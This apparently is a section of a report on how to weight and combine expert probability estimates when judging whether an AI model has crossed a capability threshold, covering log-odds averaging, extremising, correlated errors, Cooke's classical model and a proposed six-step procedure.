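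Both tendencies have exceptions. Forecasters badly underestimated revenue, which depends on whether customers find AI useful. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were mostly a little too optimistic about progress. Todd finds that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. The evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up is also weaker than the evidence on benchmarks, because the only direct comparison of what people believed with what was measured comes from 16 developers using tools that are now obsolete.

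Even a bias in a known direction is hard to correct, because the error can equally be treated as a difference or a ratio. Developers in the 2025 trial believed that they needed 80% of the usual time but really needed 119%, which is about 40 percentage points more, or one and a half times as much. The median respondent in METR's survey claimed to work three times as fast, and so to need 33% of the former time. Adding 40 points gives 73%, a speed-up of 1.4 times, while dividing the claimed speed-up by one and a half gives 2 times. For the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, the same two corrections give speed-ups of about 2 and 8 times. On Cotra's assumptions, the first would make overall progress 1.2 times as fast, and the second nearly twice as fast.

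## How should expert judgements be weighted and combined?

No group of experts has judged AI thresholds reliably, so a company or government that needs a probability should ask several people and combine their answers into one number. How it should combine them depends on how much of their evidence the people have in common and whether anyone has tested their judgement.

### Five people, five probabilities

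Suppose five people estimate the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and they answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The plain average, 27%, is the right answer if exactly one of them must be correct and each is equally likely to be. For example, they might agree about the model but interpret the wording of the threshold in five different ways.

Another method is to average the log odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Averaging the five log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 21%.

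The two methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the most sceptical person said 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall only to 26%, but the average of log odds would fall to 11%. The larger drop is reasonable if the sceptic has the strong evidence needed to justify moving from 5% to 0.1%, but dangerous if they are merely overconfident. A single answer of 0% would make the log-odds result 0% whatever the others thought. The median would stay at 20% in all these cases, so it is a safer choice when nobody has checked the judges' calibration.

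### Pushing the average further

All these averages can be too cautious. If a coin might have any bias, with every bias equally likely, someone who sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two people both say 2/3 because they watched the same toss, the combined answer is also 2/3, but if they watched different tosses, they have seen two heads between them and the answer is 3/4. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this example to show that the right way to combine two forecasts depends on whether the evidence behind them overlaps.

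Extremising corrects for the caution of an averaged forecast by pushing it away from 50%. The usual formula multiplies the log odds by a factor greater than 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this helps. People who know that they lack some of the evidence sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%, but the group has more evidence than any member. Random errors also pull a plain average towards 50%, because someone who should say 99% has far more room to err downwards than upwards.

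They tested this on 80 questions about world events, using forecasts from a pool of nearly 2,000 people. Among people who rated themselves more expert on a question, the best factor for the plain average was 2.43, which improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. Among those who rated themselves less expert, the best factor was 3.08, presumably because their forecasts were more cautious. The researchers fitted each factor to the same questions they scored it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

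For a rare event, a combined forecast should be pushed away from the base rate rather than from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) measure extremeness from the base rate in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. If the base rate for a crossing is 10%, the choice of starting point matters a great deal when combining the judgements of the five people above.

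| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% |
| Median | 20% |
| Average of log odds | 21% |
| Average of log odds, twice as far from 50% | 7% |
| Average of log odds, twice as far from the 10% base rate | 40% |

If all five started from 10% and then looked at different evidence, their evidence on balance favours a crossing. Combining this evidence should raise the probability, but the usual formula would lower it.

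Extremising can also be a mistake. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the more information the experts share, the less their average should be extremised, and that sometimes it should move back towards the base rate instead. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that, in its model, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm.

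### How many independent opinions?

A standard formula shows how much overlap matters. Suppose *n* people are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people whose errors are independent. If *r* is 0.5, half of the variation in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as the same misleading test result. Averaging cancels the personal half but leaves the shared half untouched.

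| People asked | Worth, if *r* = 0 | Worth, if *r* = 0.1 | Worth, if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

In a simple model where the strength of people's evidence follows a bell curve, this number is also the right factor for moving the average of log odds away from the base rate. For the five people above, the combined probability is 21% if they all rely on the same evidence, 33% if *r* is 0.5, and 91% if their evidence is independent. Overlap can matter far more than the choice between a plain average and an average of log odds.

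This limits how much we can learn from surveys inside one company. If the errors of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed in February 2026 had a correlation of *r* = 0.5, the group was equivalent to about two independent judges, and asking every researcher at the company would have added little. Four outsiders whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.5 independent judges. If their errors were also independent of the employees', the best combination would give the outsiders 57% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average of all 20 answers.

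Nobody has published a value of *r* for AI developers, and 0.5 is only an illustration. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) summarises research on expert panels in other subjects, where very few people have shown large error correlations. But employees of one company use the same models, see the same internal results and often own shares in it, so they are more likely to be wrong together. Anthropic's Slack polls may have made this worse, because people who vote with emoji can see how others have voted. A company could estimate *r* by asking its staff questions whose answers it can soon check, and seeing whether they err in the same direction.

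### Cooke's classical model

Instead of treating judges as equally accurate, a company can test them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to do this in the 1980s, and called it the classical model. People have since used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning and an erupting volcano on Montserrat. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the steps:

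1. Ask each expert about the unknown quantities of interest and also about some seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance.
2. Count how many true answers to the seed questions fall into each of the four intervals these values create. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them there.
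3. Calculate a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* seed questions, observed shares *s* and expected shares *p*, the organiser calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*) and looks up the result in a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom.
4. Calculate an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
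5. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
6. Average the experts' whole probability distributions, using these weights.

The illustration below uses ten seed questions and invented information scores. It assumes that the misses split evenly between too high and too low, and that the other answers split evenly around the middle value.

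| Expert | Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 80% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 19.5% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Expert C sounds the most precise but has almost no influence. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor, so narrow ranges help only experts who are also reasonably calibrated.

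To apply this to AI, an organiser could ask each judge how many times faster a developer's models are improving than before, and calculate the chance that the figure is at least 2. That chance depends on the width of the range. Assuming a bell curve with a combined middle value of 1.7, the chance is about 34% if the high value is 2.9 and about 21% if it is 2.3.

### Do the weights beat a simple average?

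Testing experts is clearly worthwhile. Colson and Cooke reported in 2018 that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores is much better than weighting them equally.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. On the product of calibration and information, the weighted combination did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted combination did better in 42.

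The weighted combinations outperformed equal weights mainly because their ranges were narrower. Their average calibration score on the new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated judge would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration was small.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was an early critic of the model. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether it gives experts a reason to be honest about each question, and how well it performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. The weighted combination did better than an equally weighted one in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they used 40.

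Cooke replied that testing the weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one of the tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast for the removed toss gives tails only a 32% chance. Removing one of the heads likewise gives heads only a 32% chance.

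That is a good objection to Clemen's test, though it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the more favourable studies, which somewhat weakens them as independent evidence. In other forecasting research, simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods", as Winkler and Poses wrote in 1993.

Cooke's own figures suggest that asking for ranges matters more than weighting. Averaging only the experts' middle values gives a typical error 1.65 times as large as using the weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as using equally weighted ones, so equal weights achieve most of the improvement. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, while both combined distributions had a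 middle value close to 200.

The weights help most when the panel includes a very good expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the weighted combination scored 2.1 times as well as equal weights on the new questions, compared with 1.2 times when that score was lower. Cooke and colleagues also showed that such skill isn't just luck. When they randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the differences between experts became much smaller.

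A developer with ten or more good seed questions should try performance weights and check them on held-back questions. If they do no better than equal weights there, or if the developer has only three or four seed questions, it should use equal weights.

### Insiders, evaluators, specialists and forecasters

The people who might judge whether an AI has crossed a capability threshold differ in skill, in what they can see, and in what they stand to gain.

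| Group | Can see | Possible source of bias | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Unreleased models and internal data | Shares, release dates, loyalty | Apparently right about Opus 4.6, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up |
| Outside evaluators | What the developer agrees to show | Need for future access | Too few scored judgements to tell |
| Domain specialists | What makes the dangerous task hard | Attention and funding for their field | Virologists expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed in the laboratory, and 5% did |
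| Trained forecasters | Public evidence | Little direct stake in the verdict | Closer on the novices, at 16%, but less accurate than experts on four AI milestones |

None of these groups deserves the most weight on every question. Staff have the best evidence about a model, but they may be the worst placed to judge their own productivity. Lorica notes that even METR, which reviewed performance data for Anthropic's unreleased models, lacked unrestricted access to either those models or the company's internal systems. Specialists in biology or hacking may know little about AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts are scarce and expensive, and rarely understand both AI development and the danger in question.

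Splitting the question is often better than arguing about whose answer counts most. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it would enable a novice to complete a dangerous procedure. AI testers could estimate the chance that the model gives correct instructions, and people who train laboratory staff could estimate the chance that a novice could follow them. If their estimates are 80% and 10%, the combined chance is 8%. If either group answered the whole question alone, it would have to guess at the part outside its expertise.

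*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a risk into separate quantities and asks experts how each would change at different levels of AI ability. The same experts estimate every quantity, because one estimate often helps with the next. This keeps the estimates consistent but loses some of the benefit of asking different specialists about different parts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) similarly uses experts to connect benchmark scores with real-world risk.

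Because experts are scarce, some researchers have tried simulating them with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated experts' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were more positive. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted to test such substitutes, though some worried about the lack of evidence that they work. A hundred simulated experts based on one model probably share most of its errors, so the formula above suggests they may be worth only one or two.

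### When good judges disagree

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when someone equally careful and well informed reaches a different conclusion. Adam Elga has defended the equal-weight view, which holds that they should trust the other person's judgement as much as their own, so if one person says 10% and the other 70%, both should move to somewhere in between. Thomas Kelly has argued that the evidence itself matters more, so if it supports 10%, the person who assessed it correctly has much less reason to move.

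This dispute changes little for most panel members, because whoever combines the answers will do the compromising. Members should report what they concluded before they knew anyone else's view. If all five people above first moved to 27%, the organiser would receive five identical answers and might mistake them for independent agreement.

The dispute matters more for a decision-maker who has their own opinion, such as Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kelly's view would let them overrule the panel if they had assessed the evidence better, but people who assess evidence badly usually think they have assessed it well. A reasonable compromise is to let them overrule the panel only for a reason that doesn't depend on the disagreement itself, such as evidence the panel lacked or a better record on seed questions.

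People should also check whether they are answering the same question from the same evidence before they average their judgements. Cotra concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't by July 15. An average of those opinions would mean very little, because they concern different dates and Cotra hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

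### A procedure for a threshold judgement

A developer or regulator could combine these methods in six steps. People have tried most of them separately for AI, but no developer seems to have published a threshold judgement that used them all.

1. **Fix the definition.** Name the measure, the period, the baseline and the result that counts. For example, a company might count a doubling if its models gain at least twice as many points on a named index in the year to June 2027 as they gained per year between March 2024 and October 2025. Developers already publish thresholds, but Anthropic's leaves the year open and doesn't name the baseline period.

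2. **Collect private estimates before any discussion.** Include people from several of the groups above. Let them exchange evidence afterwards, and then ask them again in private. The Delphi method, which dates from the 1960s, works in a similar way, with several rounds and anonymous feedback. Researchers have used Delphi and a related protocol called IDEA to estimate AI risks, but developers don't seem to have used them to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

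3. **Ask for probabilities on a fine scale.** People should be able to answer 0.5% or 3%, and should give low, middle and high values for quantities. Forecasting tournaments on AI do this routinely, but Anthropic's February survey did not.

4. **Score the judges on seed questions.** Good ones include the next model's score on an index, its time horizon and its success rate on a private set of tasks. Ten questions about one model would be too closely related, so the organiser should use several models from different developers. It should also start well before a model nears the threshold, or the scores will arrive too late. Tournaments have scored people's forecasts of AI benchmarks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, has not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. No developer seems to have weighted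 its judges in this way.

5. **Combine the answers in more than one way.** For the five people above, the average of log odds is 21%. Suppose the seed questions earn them weights of 10%, 35%, 35%, 15% and 5%, in order from the lowest estimate to the highest. The combined probability is then 16%. With equal weights and a push away from the 10% base rate that assumes a correlation of 0.5, it is 33%. By the illustrative figures given earlier, all three results justify extra monitoring and none justifies a halt to development. Only the bar for restricting access to vetted users, 17%, falls between them, so the company should look for evidence that bears on that decision. Expert panels on AI usually report medians, and nobody has tested the other methods on a threshold judgement.

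6. **Publish the spread.** Five people who all say 21% agree with one another, while the five here disagree widely, though the average of log odds is the same. The organiser should publish every estimate without names, along with each person's group, main reasons and seed score. Readers who think that insiders deserve less weight can then recalculate the result. METR published a range for the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 10 did not say how much acceleration the company expected. After the February survey, Anthropic gave METR a list of the questions and details of its follow-up with participants in a non-public document, so only METR could examine how Anthropic had reached its summary.
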